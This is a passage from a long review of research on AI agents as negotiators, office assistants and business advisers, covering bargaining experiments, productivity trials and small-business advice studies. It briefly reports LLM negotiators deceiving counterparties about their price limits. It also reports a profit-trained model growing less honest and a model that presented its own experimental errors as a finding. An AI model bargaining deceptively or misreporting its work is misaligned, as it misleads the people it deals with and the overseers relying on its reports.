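Larger experiments have used AI agents on both sides with invented price limits. In Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five models bargained with one another 15,000 times. OpenAI's o3 took 77% of the available gain as a seller and 47% as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24% as a buyer. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and then conceded quickly. It also closed more deals than any other model, so its high opening price did not drive buyers away. When no deal could benefit both sides, o3 pushed GPT-4.1 into selling at a loss 11.5% of the time.

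The models closed 86–98% of worthwhile deals, compared with 56% under the best scheme in the standard example. This is consistent with the theorem, because every seller's limit was below 90% of the item's lowest past price. A fixed price at that level would have suited all the sellers and most of the buyers who had anything to gain.

Better models can also create more value for both sides. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who didn't. Before any penalty for delay, pairs of leading models such as GPT-5.2 achieved 98.9% of the possible gain, while pairs of older models achieved 91.0%. The older models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the leading models never did.

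The split of the gain depended more on which company had made the model. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got 70% of the gain on average with Alibaba's models and 40% with OpenAI's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, so using a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a better price. An agent's ability to say no may matter more. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), fifteen agents took turns asking for money and holding it. Which agent held the money explained 22% of the variation in how much changed hands, while which agent asked for it explained only 4%. These figures exclude the agents most likely to exaggerate the difference.

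Current agents are surprisingly poor at using what they know about the other side. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents given information about the other side's preferences modelled them accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. In Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), *Used Car Salesbots*, agents that knew both sides' limits did worse than agents that knew only their own. The less informed agents opened with demands that the other side couldn't accept, and the informed ones gave way. This happened with all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

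The informed agents weren't honest either. One seller, which could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice, called $1.95 a "fair price". When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its own profit, it got better prices and became less honest, although nobody had rewarded it for lying. Training it to play both sides reduced their combined gain by up to 14% of what was available. A fixed price would have suited both sides each time, so the training lost value that a simple rule would have preserved. Larger models might learn to avoid this loss. But a company selling bargaining agents has an incentive to train them to maximise its customers' profit, and those customers have little reason to object.

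### Cheap bargaining at scale

Some people hope that AI agents will make bargaining so easy that people can settle far more of their conflicts themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if bargaining were easy. The obstacle is transaction costs, meaning the trouble of finding each other, negotiating and enforcing the result. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs.

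Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest version of the argument. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would charge diesel lorries for using their street, and a lorry's agent would pay or choose another route. A neighbour in labour would get a clear road to the hospital for free. At present, such conflicts usually end in a blanket rule or no rule, because negotiating over each lorry would take too long.

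The case for using agents to negotiate is strong where the trouble of negotiating is the only obstacle. But making negotiation easier doesn't remove people's reasons for hiding what they want. An agent loyal to the family has the same reason as the family to exaggerate the harm from diesel fumes. Krier suggests protecting people's preferences with cryptography, which could keep them private but wouldn't ensure that the agents' claims are true.

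To discourage exaggeration when a developer needs the consent of a whole street, Krier proposes that each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that all receive the same price. He argues that overstating would only risk losing the deal. But if everyone has to agree, the price must satisfy the most demanding owner. If that owner would really accept £9,000 and the developer can afford £12,000 each, claiming £11,000 would bring in another £2,000. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim. That would discourage bluffing, but it would also tax people who honestly name a high price because they love their view.

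Bargaining also needs a starting point, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Krier accepts that this is a political choice, that it affects who ends up richer, and that courts must still enforce the deals. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem to disputes like Coase's and found that, under certain assumptions, even the most efficient procedure favours keeping the starting point. If the law initially allows leaf blowers on Sundays, there will be more leaf blowing than the neighbours' true preferences justify, however good everyone's agents are.

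The Cosmos Institute published the essay, and a commenter on its website objected that a world of contracts for everything might favour whoever has the best agent, probably the rich. Krier expects agents to become cheap and suggests public vouchers for people who can't afford one. Vouchers would help if a basic agent were nearly as good as an expensive one, but in Project Deal, people with the weaker model lost money without realising it.

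Another reader pointed out that it can be useful for a task to take some effort. Writing a careful job application used to show that someone wanted the job, but it shows much less now that AI can produce hundreds. The same could happen to complaints. If sending one takes no effort, a council can no longer tell a resident who has slept badly for a month from one whose agent objects to everything.

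Better help with bargaining therefore leaves both sides better off when it finds a trade they both prefer, but may not when it only moves money from one to the other. If an agent discovers that an employee would happily give up £500 of salary to work from home on Fridays, and that her employer would rather save £500 than have her in the office, both gain, and they still gain when each has an agent. If the agent only wins her £2,000 more for the same job, the employer loses £2,000 and has a reason to get a better agent too. Once both have one, the salary may return to where it started while both sides pay for a subscription, and neither can safely cancel because the side without an agent would do worse.

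Bargaining fails the first of the five conditions when the best deal depends on facts that each side has good reason to hide. It fails the fifth when the help only changes the price.

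## Office work, customer support and programming

Faster work can help everyone involved, whereas a better price for one side of a bargain costs the other side money. If a support agent fixes a customer's booking in six minutes instead of ten, that customer finishes sooner and the next one waits less. AI systems can already do many office tasks in a fraction of the time people take, but the speed of the rest of the job limits how much this helps.

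### From a faster task to a faster job

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of s. Work that used to fill one hour now takes 1 − p hours for the part AI doesn't touch and p/s hours for the part it does, so the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the time spent on the other parts limits how much faster the whole job gets done. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If an insurance clerk spends 40% of her time writing letters and AI lets her write them ten times as fast, she gets through her whole job 1.56 times as fast. If the letters took no time, she would still get through it only 1.67 times as fast.

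| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Once an assistant helps the clerk write letters ten times faster, making them instant would raise her overall speed by less than 7%. Speeding up her phone calls as well, so that the assistant covered 80% of her job, would more than double it. As in Jones's model of research laboratories, covering more of the job soon matters more than doing one part of it better.

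The formula counts only time, so it misses any improvement in the letters. It also assumes that the clerk keeps the same mix of tasks, but people tend to do more of whatever has become easy.

### Why returns to intelligence might level off

Similar reasoning may apply to the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into two parts. Intelligence work is anything a person could do remotely, such as bookkeeping. Physical work has to happen on the spot, and includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as lifting boxes. Total output is

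Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output and τ is the weight of the physical part. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. When it is negative, the two are complements, like a cook and a recipe.

If the weights are equal, ρ is −1, and P stays at 1, increasing I from 1 to 10 raises total output from 1 to 1.82, and increasing I to 100 raises it to 1.98. Output stays below 2 however large I becomes. With these values, the equation is the same as the job formula with p at 50%.

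If ρ were 0.5 instead, so that intelligence could easily replace physical work, the same increases would raise output to 4.3 and 30, with no ceiling. The conclusion that returns level off therefore depends on ρ being negative. Kording and Marinescu take the value of ρ from estimates of how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines, which is a different kind of replacement. Intelligence and physical work seem to be complements in a haircut, but this is less obvious for a bank branch, which an app can largely replace.

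They also offer some historical evidence. Computing power doubled about every two years for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. People with exceptionally high test scores aren't proportionately more successful, and a study of gifted children turned away two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. The computing evidence is more useful. The rejection of the future laureates may show only that the tests were poor, and we can't infer much from differences among people about a system far outside the human range.

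Capable robots would raise the ceiling. In the example, the ceiling is twice the physical output, so robots that doubled physical output would double the ceiling. Returns to intelligence would still level off for any given number of robots, but that number could keep growing. Kording and Marinescu expect this growth to be slow. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, whereas the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. However, their model takes the supply of machines as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would design much cheaper robots.

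Accountants need little more than a laptop, so physical work seldom delays them. They are more likely to be waiting for a client to send receipts.

### Customer support, where beginners gained most

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in office work. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 in stages during 2020 and 2021, so the study could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

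Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents resolved roughly a third more. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The likely reason is that the assistant had learned from past chats what the best agents did, and passed it on. Agents who had used the assistant kept part of their improvement when it stopped working for a while, so they had learned some of this themselves. The beginners lacked knowledge that their colleagues already had, so a system only had to be competent to supply it. We can't tell from the study whether a system much better than the best agents would help those agents too.

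### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in a randomised trial in early 2025. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 of them work through 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were using models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like the best support agents, they already knew most of what the assistant could tell them.

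METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, and the range again included no effect.

The real gain was probably larger, because the programmers who expected most from AI increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty.

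METR has since tried other methods. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that the tasks seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. This estimate is closer to s in the formula than to the speed-up of the whole job, and METR treats it as a rough upper limit.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents said that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them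 and was confident that both were exaggerating.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used this figure to estimate the change in research output per person.

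Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning an experiment. Infinitely fast coding would at most double the researcher's output, as the job formula predicts, and the researcher would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since people wrote eight times as much, Kwa thinks the amount of other work per piece of code must not be fixed. He uses a standard economic formula in which output grows with the square root of the amount of code when everything else stays the same. Under this formula, eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

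Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5, because some of the extra code is worth little. AI-written code also tends to be longer. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers some of his estimates to about 2. That would still be a large gain, but far smaller than the eightfold increase suggests.

### Pay, hours and profits

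If AI made office workers much more productive, their pay might eventually rise. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2024. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared AI chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

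Two years after the release, using chatbots had made no detectable difference to pay or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was also true for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large benefits. Employment changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. Jobs for young workers in these occupations had declined, but the firms that adopted AI didn't cause the decline.

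Pay is an indirect measure of productivity, because an employer can keep the gains or pass them on to customers. But the gains also seem to have been small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3%. A worker would save this much by using a chatbot to do 6% of their work twice as fast. Even if the chatbot did that work instantly, the worker would save only 6%, so at that point the amount of use mattered more than the quality of the model.

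Figures for whole economies are similar. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2024 American survey in which AI users reported saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Arvind Narayanan's slides, based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, give an estimate that AI assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of American working hours, which might raise labour productivity by 0.1–0.9%.

Newer figures from companies don't show a large change yet. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which many firms had adopted generative AI but few saw much effect on employment or productivity. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026), a news roundup, reports an October analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found no rise in profit margins or in revenue per worker after inflation outside the seven largest technology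 companies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because revenue per worker can stay flat even when workers get more done. If every accountancy firm does its audits in half the time and competition halves the price, each worker completes twice as many audits for the same revenue.

### A research group tries to automate itself

Another way to find out how much of a job AI can do is to have it try the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been doing this with its own staff's tasks. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about the results. The article looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems with style and accuracy that he would rather have started again. He estimated a 50% chance that AI could do the task by about the end of 2028.

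That autumn, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says the graders used the standard they would apply to an employee. Only a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

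*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to copy, but put far too much into its chart. In November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people,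 so it is risky to let them check their own work.

More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes, since all of them are failures of thinking. No model passed a task, but that result depends partly on which tasks Epoch AI kept. It had removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

But even these tasks are easier to hand over than a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) make this point in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* about three other tests of paid work, whose tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee also has to notice that a task needs doing, find out what a colleague really wants and remember what went wrong last time.

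### Where the saved time goes

Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand, while AI drafts it in 5 minutes and a person needs 20 to check it. If 80% of drafts are good enough and the person rewrites the rest from scratch, a report takes 37 minutes on average. If only half are good enough, it takes 55 minutes, which saves only 5. If drafts were reliable enough to use without checking, a report would take 5 minutes. This is why a model that scores 65% can save so little time, and why the benefit for each task may arrive suddenly once a model becomes reliable enough.

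People also wait for one another. An architect who finishes her drawings on Tuesday instead of Friday may still wait a month for planning permission. Programmers now wait for AI too, and in METR's second trial, some of them started an unrelated task while an AI agent worked on their first one, which made it hard for them to say how long either task had taken.

Some of the time saved goes to new work. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% where employers promoted them. These tasks included reviewing the chatbot's output and writing rules for its use. Other new tasks are ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who built a tool to show how all the tasks in a project depended on one another, or redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.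 He suggests that such code might be only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. Someone can produce it twenty times as fast and still gain little, which probably explains much of the gap between speed and value in METR's survey.

Less of the saved time seems to go to leisure. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other job tasks, and recorded hours didn't fall. But payroll records wouldn't show leisure during the workday, such as reading the news after finishing a report early. That leisure benefits the employee even if the employer gains nothing.

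### Slow adoption or a lasting limit

Narayanan thinks the gains will take decades because organisations have to change first. He gives the example of factory owners who switched to electricity. At first they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvements came much later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers made their largest contribution to growth over the following two decades.

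The Danish results fit this pattern. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But even those workplaces showed no effect on pay or hours, perhaps because two years was too short. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents became common. METR's measurements of programmers have improved a good deal since then, and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled.

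Lasting limits are easiest to see in an organisation that already uses AI widely. Anthropic's staff have the company's newest models and use them for most of their code. Yet in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the overall speed-up in its progress from AI was "well short" of a doubling, and that most of it was in engineering, with less in deciding what research to do. Kwa points out that AI research also needs computing power. By one estimate he cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up a laboratory's research by only about 1.8 times if its computing power stayed the same.

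Radiology may be another example. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, even though nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. Patients and hospitals may want a person to take responsibility for the diagnosis, even if AI becomes more accurate.

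The flat figures for pay and profits are therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit. If AI assists with 3% of working hours, output would rise by only about 3% even if AI made that work instant. Anthropic's experience is better evidence. It suggests that people who use AI for most of one part of their job may get about twice as much done, and that much larger gains come only once AI takes over the other parts too. Some of the remaining work requires judgment, which better models should be able to supply. Waiting for clients, approvals and equipment will probably limit the gains for longer, because a more capable assistant can't do much about it by itself.

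Office work mostly fails the fourth of the five conditions, because AI helps people finish some tasks faster but improves the whole job much less. When AI has to do a task alone, the first condition often fails too, because models still don't produce an acceptable answer for much of Epoch AI's work.

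## Business advice to firms in Kenya and India

Business owners have to decide which tasks are worth doing, whereas office workers usually get their tasks from someone else. Many owners now ask AI systems for help with these decisions. According to OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. A trial in India showed that good advice from human consultants can make a firm much more productive. But in a Kenyan trial of an AI mentor, owners who were already struggling did worse with the mentor than without it.

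### Consultants in Indian weaving plants

In 2008, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues began providing free consulting to 17 family-owned textile firms near Mumbai for their study *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The firms ran 28 plants in total and had about 270 employees each. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes the factories as dirty and disorganised in its summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. It reports that the cloth had so many faults that 19% of the workforce was needed to check and mend it. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), a follow-up study by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, adds that 93% of the plants chosen for full help already recorded these faults, but none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

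The consultants spent about 15 days in each plant over a month, measuring things such as output, faults and stock, and then gave the managers a list of recommendations. They focused on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording faults by type and servicing looms before they break. The six control firms got little more than this. The consultants returned to the other 11 firms, chosen at random, for about 15 days a month over four more months to help managers carry out the recommendations.

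Plants with the extra help adopted about 14 more of the 38 practices, and control plants adopted four or five more. Output at the plants with extra help rose by 9.4% relative to the control plants, and productivity (output relative to labour, materials and other inputs) rose by 16.6%. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this added $325,000 a year to each plant's profits, roughly doubling them. The profit figure is less certain than the rise in output because they calculated it from the changes in production, and a 2010 draft of *Does Management Matter?* had put it at about $500,000.

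The consulting cost $75,000 for each plant that received full help, at half the consultants' normal rates, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research on business policy. It puts the market value of the full package at around $250,000 per firm. If the profit estimate is roughly right, a firm paying full price would have recovered the money within a year.

### Why the owners had not done this already

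J-PAL reports that lack of information was probably the main reason, though it calls the evidence speculative. Many owners had never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about simpler ones, such as measuring faults, but apparently didn't believe these would raise profits. The 2010 draft also describes directors who kept meaning to make changes but never found the time, and families whose quarrels prevented any decision.

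Competition didn't force badly run firms to improve, partly because well-run firms couldn't easily expand. Owners feared that outside managers would steal, so they needed a trusted relative to run each new plant. The best predictor of a firm's size was the number of men in the owner's family.

Many owners also turned down free help. The consultants contacted 66 suitable firms, and 34 were interested, but only 17 agreed to have senior managers spend one day a week on the project. This is a problem for any adviser that waits for people to ask, because owners won't ask how to run daily fault meetings if they don't know such meetings exist, and they won't accept help with them if they think the meetings are pointless.

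The trial is strong evidence that missing knowledge can hold a business back, because the practices mostly required no new equipment and the firms could have adopted them years earlier. The control plants had also received recommendations, and their small improvement probably came from the advice, since more than 100 other plants in the area didn't change on average. But the advice and a month of attention produced only about a third as much change as the full programme.

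The extra months may have worked partly by convincing the directors. Many were sceptical at first, so the consultants often tried the easiest changes in one part of a factory. When faults fell there, the directors allowed the changes elsewhere. An owner who reads that sorting faults by type will save money may not believe it until he sees it work on his own looms.

### What was left in 2017

Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017 and found that the improvements had partly lasted. Plants with full help had used 25% of the 38 practices before the trial, 60% at the end of the first study and 46% in 2017. The control plants went from 28% to 40% and then fell to 32%. Managers in the firms with full help had also copied many practices to their other plants, but few practices had spread between firms in the trial.

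Practices that saved money directly tended to last. No plant that adopted preventive maintenance, a system for clearing old stock or recording faults by type later gave it up. Plants more often dropped wall displays of written procedures and daily meetings about faults. In the plants that had received full help, a change of plant manager accounted for more than half of the dropped practices. Others lapsed when directors became busy elsewhere, so part of the problem was follow-through, as it is for people trying to exercise.

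By 2017, firms that had received full help ran about 50% more looms per worker than expected from the control firms. From this, Bloom and colleagues estimated that output per worker was 35% higher, but they no longer had the detailed production records to check the estimate. They also warn that, with only 17 firms, some of their results may be due to chance.

### An AI mentor on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested a much cheaper adviser with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made between about $15 and $340 a month.

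The trial ran from May to November 2023. For the first three months, the researchers only surveyed the owners about their revenue and profits. They then gave half the owners a WhatsApp assistant based on GPT-4 and the other half standard business guides, and continued the surveys for about two more months. The guides were a good comparison because they let the second group feel that they were getting help too, although only one owner mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

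The researchers instructed the assistant to give three to five practical suggestions per answer and to keep them suitable for Kenya. For example, it would suggest raising money through an informal savings group, where GPT-4 might otherwise have suggested venture capital. One owner of a fast-food stall next to a minibus terminus asked how to get ahead of the other stalls there. The assistant suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness. It didn't ask what the other stalls sold or which of the owner's dishes made money.

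On average, the assistant made almost no difference to revenue and profits. The estimated effect on an index of the two was 0.05 or −0.01 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers treated extreme values, with plausible effects from about −0.14 to 0.16. But the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners in the bottom half by performance before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those in the top half "may have benefited by over 15%".

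The evidence that weaker owners lost is stronger than the evidence that stronger owners gained. In the 2024 version, the plausible range for the effect on weaker owners was entirely below zero, while the range for stronger owners just included zero. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, left out the "may" and said that the assistant boosted strong businesses by 15%.

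### Similar questions, different choices

Otis and colleagues found in their later analysis that weaker and stronger owners asked the assistant similar questions. Both groups asked about finding new business ideas, farming, finance and customers in similar proportions, and sent similar numbers of messages. A program trained to tell from the messages whether an owner was strong or weak did no better than guessing. The assistant's answers were similar as well. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues had attributed the weaker owners' results to their asking for help with harder business problems.

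Weaker and stronger owners differed in which suggestions they used. The average owner received nearly 24, some generic and others more specific. In the surveys, 39% of weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant described more unusual changes. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, another found a way to keep the power on during blackouts, and a car-wash owner introduced a popular new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

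A price cut can easily harm a business. Suppose a shop buys bread at 40 shillings a loaf and sells 100 loaves a day at 50, for a profit of 1,000 shillings. If it cuts the price to 45, it has to sell 200 loaves to make the same profit. If the shop across the road cuts its price too, the first shop probably won't sell nearly that many.

Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners had better judgement about which advice suited their business. That is plausible, but they looked for the explanation after seeing the results, and had already changed it once. Weaker owners may also have chosen the changes they could afford. A car-wash owner has to buy the new detergent before earning anything from it, but can cut prices without any savings. A trial that gave some owners money along with the assistant could help separate these explanations. The charity GiveDirectly has offered both money and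 a chatbot to 832 people in rural Rwanda, who asked the chatbot about family conflicts and sick children as well as market prices.

The assistant's judgement was also limited. The researchers mention that when Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending business, it sold items at a loss and gave products away. A model with that weakness can't be relied on to warn a struggling shopkeeper against a discount.

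### What the Kenyan owners had to do themselves

The Indian consultants examined each plant before recommending changes, then measured whether they worked. The Kenyan assistant's advice relied only on what owners typed, and the typical owner sent about nine messages. Nobody visited the business, looked at its accounts or asked a week later whether a discount had brought in more customers.

The consultants also did much of the selecting for managers. Their 38 practices were already standard in successful factories, so even one picked at random would probably have been useful. A Kenyan owner had to find the few good ideas in a mixed list and then carry them out alone. This may be why the pattern was the reverse of the one in customer support, where beginners gained most from AI. A support agent gets a suggested reply to the waiting customer and doesn't have to decide what kind of problem to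 work on.

Other differences between the trials make them harder to compare. The Indian firms were large, well established and all in one industry, so the consultants knew what a well-run weaving plant looked like. There may be no equivalent standard for a one-year-old fast-food stall. Human contact isn't enough by itself either. *Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in Peru that offered small-business owners up to 22 weekly classes. The owners learned more and ran some things better, but their revenue didn't measurably rise.

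The assistant's great advantage is its low cost. David Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that it costs only a few dollars per person once developed. He thinks the experiment is "just a few tweaks away" from helping most owners, and mentions some evidence that adding human coaches helps. Having a coach visit each business would raise the cost, but might still be far cheaper than hiring a consulting firm.

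### Newer and more guided trials

More guidance seems to help beginners with planning. In *Business Model Design Support System Using Generative AI*, Watanabe and Uchihira (2025) tested a system that guides users through a business plan using ready-made prompts and examples from a database of real businesses. It was particularly useful to people new to business planning and AI, while experts managed well with an ordinary AI system. This is the opposite of the Kenyan split, but the participants were designing business models, so the experiment can't show whether beginners would have earned more.

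A larger trial of 515 fast-growing startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), did measure revenue. All the startups got advanced AI models, credits to use them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

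The startups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as those that didn't. One, which built a system to sort contracts, check the rules and price its bids, went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. Both groups had the same AI tools, so this is good evidence that a lack of insight was limiting the startups, and that a fairly small amount of insight can be valuable to a firm able to use it.

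The gains were again uneven, with the largest at or above the 90th percentile of results. In Kenya, the firms that started out strongest benefited most, but that may not have been true here, because a startup can begin with no customers and finish near the top. A few firms did extremely well, but the figures don't show whether anyone could have identified them beforehand. The figures also give no sign that the examples harmed weaker firms.

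Some businesses avoid the problem of choosing which advice to follow by building AI directly into their work. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at a large online retailer, where AI raised sales in several of the seven processes tested. The retailer's managers had already chosen where AI was likely to help, and the shoppers didn't have to follow any advice.

It is still unclear whether a newer model would stop weaker owners from losing money. A trial of AI mentoring in Uganda runs until December 2027 (AEA RCT Registry, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*). In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action is helping to test voice lessons and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a planned trial in Chile that teaches record-keeping, marketing and stock control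 through examples of what to ask an AI system. Those lessons might also help owners judge the answers they get.

For now, advice seems to help firms when the adviser has examined the business and stays to help with the changes, or when the owner is already good at telling which ideas will work. An AI system with access to a shop's sales and costs could do part of that examination, or at least calculate how many more loaves the shop would have to sell to make up for a discount. In the Indian control plants, the third of the five conditions was mostly not met, because managers had the recommendations but didn't act on many of them. For the weaker Kenyan owners, the fourth was not met, because they acted on advice that didn't suit their business.

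## Would a far more capable adviser do better?

The AI mentor in Kenya ran on GPT-4, and the British trial of personal advice used GPT-4o. Of the advisers in these trials, only the Go and chess engines reasoned far better than the best humans about the problems they were given. A superintelligence might therefore succeed where the other advisers failed. No trial can test this yet, but the results so far make some of the arguments more convincing than others.

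### The case for large gains

Optimists expect a much better reasoner to ask better questions. The models in the Oxford symptom trial seldom asked for the details people left out, whereas Google's AMIE usually got the information it needed. Asking a good question requires some idea of what the answer might be. A father who wants his teenage son to talk to him may need someone to ask him when they last did something the son had chosen. The expectation of better questions has the most evidence behind it, though nearly all of it comes from medicine.

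A superintelligent adviser could also draw on years of information about a person. Amodei imagines an "AI coach" that studies a person's interactions and helps them become more effective. Having only a survey or a few summaries about a person did little to improve chatbots' help, but a coach with five years of records might notice that a woman's arguments with her sister nearly always follow a bad night's sleep. Finding that pattern takes sustained attention and a long memory more than exceptional intelligence, so an ordinary model with the same records might find it too.

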